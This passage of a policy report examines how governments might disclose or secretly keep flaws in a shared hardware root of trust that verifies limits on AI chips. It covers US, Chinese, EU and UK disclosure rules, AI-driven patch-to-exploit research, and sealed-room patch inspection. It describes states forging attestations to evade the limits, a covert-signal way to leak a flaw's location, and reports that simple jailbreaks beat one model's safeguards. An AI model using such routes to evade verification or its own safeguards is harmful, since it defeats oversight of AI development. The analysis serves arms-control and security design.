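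If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the board retains the flaw, it reviews that decision every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public.

A disputed case could take about two months from submission to disclosure, even without an appeal. The notice, replies and talks take up to 13 business days, the board normally meets once a month, and telling the maker adds seven business days. The board can meet sooner if the need is urgent. Until it decides, nobody starts on a repair, and a rival who already knows about the flaw can keep using it. In the one-year model, this delay would come before the exposure window.

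The board can also take a course between silence and full disclosure: it can circulate defensive advice without revealing the flaw, restrict how American agencies use the flaw, or tell allied governments in secret. These options would be tempting with a shared root of trust, because the United States and its allies could take precautions around their own chips while the rival remained unaware of the flaw. Those precautions would not stop evasion by the rival.

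### The questions the board would consider

Annex B of the charter lists the questions that agencies must consider. It assigns no scores or weights to the questions, so two agencies can give the same answers and still reach different decisions.

The first questions are about exposure: where people use the product, how widely they use it, how many versions have the flaw, and whether hostile actors would exploit it if they knew about it. Far fewer organisations would own the shared device than own Windows computers, but the owners would include the operators of each country's most advanced AI data centres. Every chip with the same firmware would have the flaw, and a rival state would have an obvious reason to exploit it.

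Agencies then consider what access an attacker needs, whether the flaw is enough on its own to cause harm, and how likely hostile actors are to discover it. A flaw in an ordinary product is less worrying if an attacker needs physical access, but here the rival owns the chips and already has that access. The flaw is enough on its own for evasion, though not for spying on American chips. The likelihood of discovery is *q* in the one-year model, and officials would have to estimate it mostly from the weak evidence on rediscovery.

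Another group of questions covers severity: how much users rely on the product's security, how serious the consequences could be, and what an attacker would gain. The answers would be close to the worst possible, because the whole agreement relies on the device. But whereas criminals use a Windows flaw to attack other people's computers, a rival would use this flaw on its own chips. No American computer would be damaged, but the United States would lose its assurance that the rival is obeying the limit.

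Annex B's questions about patches are awkward to answer for a shared root of trust. Officials have to consider whether adversaries would reverse-engineer a patch to find the flaw, but the rival would not need to, because as a co-signer it would examine the change before approving it. Officials also have to consider whether enough American government systems, businesses and consumers would install the patch to make up for what attackers would learn from it. American data centres could install it quickly, but stopping evasion requires the patch to run on the rival's chips, and the rival may not want to install it. The parties could force the rival to update by rejecting attestations from the old firmware or by letting that firmware expire, but nothing in Annex B prompts officials to consider this.

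Agencies must also judge how likely the maker is to produce an effective patch and how many systems would remain unpatched after a year. They can look at the company's record when the flaw is in commercial software, but for the shared device they would have to predict whether rival governments would sign the patch.

The remaining defensive questions are whether users could protect themselves in some other way and whether defenders could detect an attack. An intruder in an American data centre might leave traces on the centre's network, but evasion in a rival's data centre would leave traces only there. The United States would have to depend on inspections or spies to detect it.

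On the other side, agencies consider the flaw's present and future value for intelligence, cyber operations and criminal investigations. They ask how reliably it works, whether it gives an advantage against high-priority targets, whether they could get the same benefit another way, and whether disclosing it would reveal secret sources or methods. Two of these considerations favour keeping such a flaw secret, because a rival's leading AI data centres would certainly be high-priority targets and there might be few other ways into their chips.

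Yet no question on the list covers what may be the flaw's most valuable use, removing the limits on America's own chips. That would not collect intelligence, attack an enemy or help solve a crime. An agency might call it a national security purpose, but the charter recognises only lawful purposes, and secretly breaching a binding agreement would be hard to describe as lawful.

The annex's last two questions are what would happen to the government's relations with industry, and to its relations with other countries, if others discovered that it knew of the flaw. The second question is minor for most software, but for this device it could determine whether the government discloses the flaw. A rival who learned that the United States had kept the flaw secret would have good reason to suspect it of cheating, and might leave the agreement.

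After working through the same list of questions, officials who mainly feared evasion by the rival would probably favour disclosure, while those who believed that nobody else could find the flaw might recommend keeping it secret.

### Where the charter fits badly

The charter works best when the maker is a private company that wants to fix its product. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that the NSA told Microsoft about CVE-2020-0601, a severe flaw in Windows, instead of exploiting it, and won praise for doing so. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that Windows used to check who had signed a program, so it was similar in kind to the imagined one. Microsoft could write and release the patch without asking any foreign government.

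The shared device's firmware would probably come from a joint body with engineers from every party, so telling the maker about a flaw would mean telling the rival. The charter also lets the government inform a maker indirectly, which can hide who found the flaw, but the rival would still learn what the flaw was.

The charter's definition of a publicly known flaw could also keep the flaw out of review. Only flaws that are not publicly known enter the process, and a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. Suppose American spies learn that the rival's engineers on the joint body have found the flaw and told no one. If those engineers count as the vendor, no agency has to submit the flaw for review, even though the United States has just learned that its rival could exploit it. The American engineers on the joint body might count as the vendor too,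 which would exempt any flaw they found from the start. An agency that wanted to avoid a review could use either argument.

Agreements with partners can also take a flaw out of the normal process. If an allied intelligence service tells an American agency about a flaw on condition that it stays secret, the agency records it internally and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. Flaws involved in sensitive operations are handled the same way, and the details are in a classified annex. America's allies would have their own reasons to study a device that governed the leading AI chips, so this exemption could cover some of the most important flaws.

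Under a separate rule, an agency that finds a flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for it and submits it to the board. A signature check is a cryptographic function, and the US government might well want the NSA's approval before it trusted the device with secret work. In that case, an Energy Department laboratory that found the imagined flaw would have to hand it over to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The other agencies would still see the submission and could object to the NSA's recommendation, but the NSA would write the first description of the flaw and its importance.

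### Whether a treaty could override the charter

The parties could avoid many of these problems by promising to disclose any flaw they found in the shared device. In the United States, such a promise would take priority over the charter if it were legally binding. The charter is an executive branch policy that the president can change without a vote in Congress. A treaty approved by the Senate has the force of federal law, though American courts will not enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Under international law, a state cannot use its domestic rules to excuse breaking a treaty. But rival states often settle for political promises with no legal force, which would leave the charter unchanged unless the president ordered an exception.

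An agreement between the states would need an explicit duty to disclose flaws, because a general promise not to interfere with verification could fail to cover a state that keeps a flaw secret. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. Under a similar rule, a state that used a flaw to forge attestations would clearly be in breach, but one that only knew of the flaw would not, because it would be neither interfering with anything nor concealing a forbidden activity.

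They would also have to decide whether the duty to disclose covered flaws that a state learned of from an ally. If they left this unclear, one agreement could require the United States to disclose a flaw to its rival while another required it to keep the flaw secret for its ally. The charter would favour secrecy, because its exemption for partner agreements deals with promises that restrict disclosure, and the charter has no equivalent for promises that require disclosure.

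Even a clearly written duty to disclose would be hard to enforce. Satellite photographs may reveal a hidden missile, but knowledge of a flaw can fit in a few pages of notes. A state that disclosed a flaw after keeping it secret for three years could claim that its analysts had found it the previous week. The other parties might never be able to prove otherwise unless someone leaked the records.

### What the American figures reveal

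US law requires an annual report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that it had reconsidered. The number that vendors patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

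About a quarter of the disclosures, 10 flaws, came from reconsidered earlier cases, which suggests that the yearly reviews have some effect. But the appendix does not give the number of flaws the government retained, so readers cannot calculate how often the board chooses secrecy. It also leaves out how serious the flaws were, which products they affected and how long the government had known about them. It does not count the flaws that skipped the normal review because of partner agreements or sensitive operations.

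The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A percentage like this can mislead because an agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep a tenth that is more useful to it than the other nine together. It could also use a flaw for a year or two before disclosing it.

Kenway and Garcia (2021) argued in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the American process lacked enough accountability, transparency and public trust. The missing information would be a greater problem under an agreement on AI. If the rival's analysts read that the United States had disclosed 39 flaws, they could not tell whether it had kept any flaw in the shared device secret. The missing data on patches would matter too, because an unrepaired flaw would leave every party's chips exposed, and the government that reported it would have no routine for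 checking whether it was ever repaired.

An essay in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, lists critics' demands to identify everyone involved in the assessments, give the private sector a seat, agree on standards, shorten the time agencies may keep a flaw secret and review retained flaws more often. More frequent reviews would be useful for a shared root of trust, since a new AI model might let a rival find a retained flaw long before the next yearly review. A seat for the private sector would bring in outside opinions but not give the rival any say.

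### China's two-day rule

China's rules on flaws in network products, which took effect in September 2021, apply to hardware as well as software. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix unless they first consult the maker and the authorities. They also may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

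The government has pressured finders as well as makers. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component that millions of systems used. Alibaba reported it to Log4j's American maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Alibaba had done what most security researchers would expect, and the two-day deadline formally applied only to makers.

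People outside China worry that the reports the ministry receives help state hackers. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand* that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that this probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, describes a broader effort since 2016 to channel East Asia's market for zero-days towards China's military and intelligence services.

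There is also older evidence that Chinese intelligence has influenced how the country handles flaws. The Ministry of State Security runs one of China's public databases of flaws. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart but was unusually slow to publish some that hackers were exploiting. In 2018, the company found that the database's operators had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 flaws, which made the delays harder to see.

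This evidence is circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers can receive the reports, but did not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft's explanation depends largely on timing, and Chinese hackers might have used more zero-days that year for other reasons. Lawfare reviewed a report on the American and Chinese markets for zero-days and observed that its section on China described American views of the Chinese system and did not draw directly on Chinese experts. Lawfare conceded that such experts would be hard to find in the present climate.

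Even without proof, the evidence is strong enough that it would be prudent for an American official deciding whether to disclose a flaw to a joint body with Chinese members to assume that Chinese intelligence would see the report and exploit the flaw until the fix arrived. In the one-year model, this means setting *e* close to 1, which makes secrecy more attractive whenever the fix is slow.

China's 2021 rules govern companies and researchers, but they don't set out how the country's own intelligence services should decide whether to disclose a flaw they have found. If a Chinese agency found the imagined flaw, the rules would not oblige it to tell the device's maker.

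### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, all through a single reporting platform. The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. For a flaw, the 14 days begin once a fix or another remedy is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

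These duties apply only to an actively exploited flaw, which the Act defines as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A state that uses the imagined flaw to evade the rules on its own chips has that permission, because it is the owner. The manufacturer would therefore have no duty to report this use, the most worrying one, even if it had proof. It would have to report evidence that a rival was using the flaw to spy on someone else's data centre.

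The Act also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence. An AI chip on general sale would probably not qualify, even if it contained a device that states had agreed to govern together, but a special version for government data centres might. The Act's duties fall on manufacturers, so they don't require a European intelligence service to report what its own analysts have found.

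The British process is closer to the American one. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published it in November 2018. It starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw and refers it to a more senior board if they can't agree or want to keep it secret. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, has an important role in the final decision and can refer exceptional cases upwards, as far as the foreign secretary. The government reviews the flaws it has kept secret at least once a year.

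Britain gives its defensive experts more authority than the United States does, and an independent commissioner oversees the process. But the decision stays mostly within the intelligence agencies, whereas the American board includes departments responsible for trade, energy and diplomacy. Diplomats' views would be important for a shared root of trust, because they would have to deal with the consequences if the rival discovered the secret. The British process also exempts flaws that a partner has assessed and shared. If Britain and the United States each relied on the other's assessment, a flaw that one had decided to retain could pass to the other without a fresh review.

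### The flood of flaws and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Governments designed these procedures when zero-days were fairly scarce. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change its process for retaining them because AI will soon find many more. Daniel knows the process well from coordinating cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House. Healey and Daniel also recall that the United States was among the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, and that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some because they were so dangerous.

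A board that considers flaws one at a time might struggle to keep up with AI tools that search for them. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which uses AI to search for flaws, had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. That is about 159 times the number that the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. The comparison is rough, because the government's figure leaves out the flaws it retained and Glasswing reports its findings without going through the board. But if government agencies search with similar tools, they could easily find more flaws than the board can discuss at a monthly meeting.

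Speed is also a problem, because a two-month review looks very slow compared with how quickly attackers can act. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to produce an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It also cites the security company Mandiant as saying in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits.

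For a shared root of trust, the argument about speed is stronger than the argument about numbers. A small, closely checked device might bring the board only a few flaws over several years, so the board could discuss each one at length. But it would have to fit them in among hundreds of flaws in ordinary software, and a delay would do more harm because the repair would still have to wait for foreign signatures after the board's decision.

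The Trump administration has responded to the flood with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, launched in mid-July 2026 under an executive order signed on June 2. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, support it. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) interpreted the order as a plan for companies to confidentially fix flaws in the most critical systems before malicious actors knew about them.

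Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real and helps to decide which are most urgent. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle passes the flaws on through VINCE, an existing Carnegie Mellon University platform that connects people who find flaws with the companies that have to fix them. It does not replace the older disclosure programmes. Its purpose is to get flaws fixed, whereas the equities process decides whether the government should keep a flaw secret when it has found the flaw itself.

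Critics doubt it will achieve much. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing this work well. He added that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the government should restaff that agency instead of creating something new. Others questioned the Treasury's lead role because the department has no history of coordinating disclosure. The team at Carnegie Mellon may also have too few analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months.

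Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing flaws, says in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a clearinghouse could save software maintainers a lot of work by checking reports and removing duplicates before they arrive. But it can coordinate only the organisations that join, and researchers elsewhere will keep searching as they please. She also doubts that finding flaws was ever the main difficulty. When she wrote, companies and volunteers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported.

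Her most serious warning is that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for any hacker who broke into it. A flaw in a shared root of trust would be one of the most valuable items in the store, because it could let a thief evade an international agreement. Storing the report would therefore raise the chance that the rival got the flaw without having to find it independently.

Schlangen (2026) asks in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* who decides when the affected vendor is told. In June, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* criticised the executive order, saying it had no disclosure route for flaws that AI models discover. It argued that the order made it normal for AI laboratories to notify the government in advance, but not to notify the people who have to defend their systems.

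Suppose an American AI laboratory finds the imagined flaw while testing a new model on the device's published design. If it reports the flaw to Gold Eagle, American officials will know of it before the joint body does. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, is one of the departments that manage the clearinghouse. The laboratory could choose whether to report the flaw, unlike a Chinese company under the two-day rule, and Gold Eagle is supposed to pass the flaw on. Even so, a Chinese official might distrust this arrangement as much as American officials distrust China's ministry.

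### Who learns first

The order in which people hear of a flaw depends heavily on who found it and where.

| Rule | Flaws it covers | Who learns first | When the maker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charter | Flaws that US agencies discover or acquire | US agencies | After a decision to disclose, if there is one |
| British process | Flaws that British intelligence discovers | British intelligence agencies | After a decision to disclose, if there is one |
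| Gold Eagle | AI-discovered flaws that participants choose to report | The finder, then the clearinghouse | After the clearinghouse has checked the report, unless the finder tells the maker directly |
| Chinese rules | Flaws that a maker learns of in its own product | The maker, then the ministry within two days | Before the ministry |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that a maker knows attackers are exploiting | The maker, then the authorities within 24 hours | Before the authorities |

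None of these rules requires a government to tell a rival about a flaw that its own agencies have found. If a government did disclose one, that could also trigger a reporting duty under another country's rules. Suppose the American board votes to disclose the imagined flaw, and the NSA reports it to the joint body. China's representatives learn of it immediately because their engineers have to help check the repair. If a Chinese company on the joint body supplies the device in China, it may also have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days. The ministry could then pass the report to intelligence officers who have no part in the repair.

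The parties might try to prevent this by agreeing that only named engineers may read a flaw report until a fix is ready. The Chinese company would then have to break either the agreement or Chinese law, unless China exempted the device from its rules. The American engineers would need a similar restriction, or they could pass a Chinese report to the NSA on the day it arrived.

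## What co-signers learn before a fix is installed

Even if only named engineers may read the first report of a flaw, every co-signer eventually receives the repaired firmware and has to decide whether to sign it. A careful co-signer will examine the new code before signing and learn what the flaw is while every device is still running the old code.

### Why inspecting a patch gives the flaw away

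In the imagined flaw, an oddly formatted update file makes the guarantee processor skip part of its signature check. An engineer might fix this by adding a few lines that reject such files. The co-signers receive the new source code (the human-readable form of the program) along with the finished firmware. Each co-signer builds its own copy of the firmware from the source code and confirms that it is identical to the file it has to sign, because otherwise someone could show it harmless code and have it sign something else. The co-signer then compares the new source code with the old. Only a few lines differ, and from them it can tell which files the old firmware wrongly accepts.

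When co-signers first receive a fix, nobody can install it because it doesn't have enough signatures. With ordinary software, attackers and users usually receive a patch on the same day, so a user who installs it quickly may be safe. Under joint signing, possible attackers among the co-signers see the patch before anyone can install it, so the other owners can't use it to protect themselves, however quickly they act.

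The parties could avoid this by agreeing to sign updates without inspecting them, but then their keys would give them no protection. Whoever wrote an update could add a hidden command that halts a rival's chips, or a loophole for their own chips. Something similar happened in 2020, when Russian intelligence hackers planted malicious code in an update to Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, signed the update without noticing, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

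### From patch to working attack

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed that software could do part of an attacker's work. Given patches for five Microsoft programs, their system produced what they called an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has a patch also has an exploit, and that whoever receives a patch first could attack everyone still waiting for it.

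In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security objected that Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" for any input that triggered the flaw, though triggering the flaw is only one step towards a working attack. An expert still had to do the rest by hand, which could take weeks.

AI models can now do much of the remaining work. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model from late 2025 the patches for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model triggered 56 of the flaws in a single run and 64 after repeated attempts. A successful run took about 12 minutes and cost about $2.50 on average. However, as in 2008, a crash was enough to count as a success.

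Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested whether an AI model could turn patches into complete attacks. They gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. It built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. They also gave it 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without source code. For eight of these, it built an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. By comparison, Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

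The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it used one component without the rest of the browser's defences. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, attacked the whole browser with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. But the whole project cost more than $100,000, and the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed to compromise it.

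In November, Riley reported Google's statement that an AI framework had turned security patches into exploits with no human involved (*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

Co-signers on both sides could therefore use such tools. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 built exploits at a rate close to Mythos Preview's in a test on browser engines. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Safeguards would hardly matter to a government, because it could retrain a downloaded model on its own computers or build one that has no safeguards.

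None of these tests involved a root of trust, so the times are only a rough guide. A root of trust has much less code than a browser, so the extra flaws that a complete attack sometimes needs may be harder to find. But a co-signer would have the full source code, the exact change and thousands of its own chips to test on. The parties should probably plan on a rival needing no more than a few days.

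### How long hardware repairs take

An exploit that takes two days to build is most useful if the repair takes months, as repairs to processor flaws often do. The researchers who reported the following four flaws published the dates.

| Flaw | Private report to the maker | Public disclosure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre (Intel and others) | June 1, 2017 | January 3, 2018 | 216 |
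| Downfall (Intel) | August 24, 2022 | August 8, 2023 | 349 |
| Zenbleed (AMD) | May 15, 2023 | July 24, 2023 | 70 |
| Microcode signature flaw (AMD) | September 25, 2024 | February 3, 2025 | 131 |

The first three could leak passwords and other data from a processor. The microcode flaw most closely resembles a flaw in a root of trust because it involved a faulty signature check. AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17, after 83 days, and they then had about seven weeks to install it before the flaw became public. A flaw can also become public before every affected chip has a fix. When Zenbleed was disclosed, AMD had fixed some of its server chips, but owners of many desktop and laptop chips had to wait until late 2023.

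During these periods, the makers tried to limit knowledge of the flaw to people helping with the repair. On a joint body, those people would include a rival's engineers. Suppose a rival had learned of the microcode flaw on the first day and needed two days to build an attack. It could have used the attack for 81 days before AMD's customers received any fix, and for 129 days before the flaw became public.

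In the one-year model, if the rival is certain to exploit the flaw, an exposure window of 131 days raises the threshold for keeping the flaw secret from 0.25 to about 0.61. A window as long as Downfall's would raise it above 1, so a state would do better to stay silent even if it were certain that its rival also knew about the flaw.

The guarantee processor might take less time to repair than Meltdown did, because it is a small device with a single design. The Meltdown repair involved several chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies, and the updates had to work on many different machines. But engineers would still have to test new firmware for the guarantee processor carefully, because a faulty update could disable a country's AI chips.

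The published design would let the state that finds a flaw shorten the window by writing and testing the repair before it tells anyone. The other co-signers would then see the flaw and the finished patch at the same time. If they needed two weeks to inspect and install it, the threshold would rise only to about 0.29. But a rival that had already found the flaw could keep using it while the finder worked in secret. The co-signers would also have to check a patch written entirely by a rival government, the kind they would least want to approve in a hurry.

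### Meltdown and the Chinese companies

Companies in a rival state can learn of a hardware flaw before the maker's own government does. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Intel had told a group of large customers about Meltdown and Spectre, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. A leaked Intel memo suggests that some computer makers received notice on November 29, 2017, five weeks before the flaws became public.

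The Department of Homeland Security learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws from news reports, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known about them. The Senate later questioned 12 technology companies. Senator John Thune said that only IBM reported contacting the government before January 3, 2018, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Intel said it had planned to brief officials before an announcement scheduled for January 9, but the news broke six days early. Digital Trends reported that Google, whose researchers had found the flaws, had already extended its usual 90-day publication deadline twice.

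The Chinese government is suspected, but not known, to have learned of the flaws early. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" because the Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had passed on the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its confidentiality agreement with Intel. HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government* reported that security experts saw no evidence that anyone had misused the information. China has since introduced its two-day reporting rule, so a similar case today would give American officials more reason for suspicion.

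Early notice also let Microsoft, Google and Amazon protect their cloud customers before the details of Spectre and Meltdown came out, while smaller cloud companies that got no warning had to rush to respond. Keeping every Chinese company uninformed would have left Chinese users in the same position. According to i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*, witnesses at a Senate hearing in July 2018 saw no good way to coordinate a major repair while keeping the Chinese government out of it.

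### Microsoft's early warnings in 2025

Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. Its members have included Chinese companies. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one of them, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code from the programme leaked.

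A more serious case followed in July 2025, when hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents internally. A researcher had demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Microsoft released its first patches on July 8, but it traced the earliest attempted attacks to July 7. It blamed three groups based in China and said two of them worked for the Chinese state. China denied involvement.

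Dustin Childs, of the company that ran the contest, said members of the programme had received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the attack. The timing is consistent with a leak but does not prove one, because the attackers could have found the flaws themselves or got the details from another source.

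Without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, according to an August 2025 Bloomberg report. Those members would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the patch, so they would stay in the programme but lose their head start. A jointly governed root of trust could not use the same remedy, because a co-signer that receives only a general description cannot check what it is signing.

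### Ways to narrow the exposure window

A partial solution is to let experts from each co-signing state inspect the patch but prevent them from telling anyone what they see. Each state would send a few experts to a guarded room with no outside connection. They would check the patch on computers that never leave the room, approve or reject it, and stay there until devices had installed it. Microsoft already lets governments, including China's, examine its source code at controlled sites, although their experts leave afterwards.

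An inspector would need to smuggle out very little information to help their government find the flaw. Suppose the firmware has about 1,000 separate functions (small units of code). Ten yes-or-no signals are enough to identify one of them, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The inspector could send those signals through agreed phrases in a call home. Their government could then probably find the flaw in that function, using the published design and a capable AI model.

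A sealed room would therefore have to block nearly all communication, possibly for weeks, and each government would have to accept its inspectors' verdict without hearing their reasons. Calling the inspectors together would also reveal that something was wrong. The parties could avoid this by scheduling regular sessions for routine updates, which they would need anyway if firmware expired every few months. But with sessions every three months, an urgent repair would wait about six weeks on average.

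Accidental leaks are a danger too. In October 2026, details of two severe flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked before the patch. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reported a suspicious request to one of OffSeq's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to four days before the patch.

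A short signing deadline limits how long a co-signer can use what it learns. Allowing a week for inspection and another for installation would do a lot to prevent evasion, because most large training runs take longer than that. It would do much less to prevent theft, because a rival that built an exploit in a day would have almost two weeks to steal a model's weights, and no later patch could undo the theft. The one-year model spreads the loss evenly over the year, so it understates the risk of theft during short windows.

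Deadlines also increase the risk that a malicious update passes review. AI could help, because *SoK* found that AI agents have been able to check their own patches without human help since October 2025. But checking that a patch repairs a flaw is easier than checking that its author has hidden nothing else in it, especially when the author works for a skilled intelligence service.

Encryption could shorten the second part of the window, after the co-signers have signed. Each device would first download an encrypted copy of the update. Once almost every device had a copy, the parties would publish the decryption key and all the devices would install the update at once. Data centres without an outside connection could receive the update on a disk and the key, which is very short, by hand. Microsoft's managed update service currently takes seven days, typically, to offer a Windows patch to 90%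 of devices, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Sending out the patch encrypted and releasing the key later would stop outsiders from studying it while other devices waited for the fix, but the co-signers would have read it before signing. To protect the devices from them too, the parties would have to hold the inspection in a sealed room and keep the inspectors inside until the key was released. They would also have to stop accepting attestations from the old firmware soon afterwards, so that every state had to install the fix.

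The parties could also respond to a report with a temporary measure that reveals less than the patch. For example, they might sign a reduced version of the firmware in advance, with every optional feature switched off. If somebody reported a flaw in one of those features, all the devices could change to the reduced version while engineers prepared the repair. Switching off all the features together would not reveal which one was faulty. This would not work for the imagined flaw, because a device cannot do without its signature check.

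Even a vague warning may now reveal too much. Willison (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shared a fix for web software written in OCaml, and within about ten minutes his website received probes for the same type of flaw. Automated probes are common, so this could have been a coincidence. But tl;dr sec adds that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote an exploit for him in under a minute from a vague description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

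That flaw was of a simple, familiar kind, and one that had survived years of expert review would probably be harder to find from a hint. But rivals would learn from any temporary measure that the current firmware had a serious flaw, and they could start searching for it with their best models that same day.

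## Ways to make disclosure more attractive than secrecy

When a state reports a flaw, its rivals can exploit it until the fix is running everywhere. In the one-year model, silence is better whenever *q* < *v*/*L* + *we*. An agreement could encourage disclosure by making a secret flaw less useful (a lower *v*), by making it more likely that the rival has found it too (a higher *q*), or by giving the rival less time to exploit a report (a lower *w*). It could also reward states that disclose or punish those that don't, though the model doesn't include these incentives.

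### Joint testing and open bounties

The parties could search for flaws together, with engineers from every state attacking the same devices and reporting what they find to the joint body. This raises *q*, because a state that finds a flaw knows that skilled rivals are studying the same code with the same equipment.

Aarne and Petrie also propose paying outsiders bounties for finding flaws in the design and the manufacturing process, and giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. Random selection would stop a manufacturer from handing out only its best devices. Researchers need real devices because some attacks do not depend on a mistake in the code. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 chip, and four entries succeeded. One of them, which Petrie and Aarne cite, used a laser pulse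 to get past the chip's check on its firmware.

Outside researchers also weaken one of the reasons for secrecy. If a bounty hunter will report the flaw anyway, silence only postpones the period in which the state's own chips are exposed. Suppose the fix takes three months and the rival is certain to exploit the flaw in the meantime, so the threshold for *q* is 0.5. If an outsider has an even chance of reporting the flaw during the year, on average halfway through, the threshold falls to 0.42. If a report is certain, the threshold is 0.25, the same as with an instant fix.

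A government that joined the testing could still cheat by having its engineers report minor flaws and pass the serious ones to its intelligence service. It could also pay researchers far more than the bounty for the flaws they find. Under China's rules on sharing unpublished flaws abroad, a Chinese researcher could safely claim a bounty only if the authorities accepted the joint body as the device's maker.

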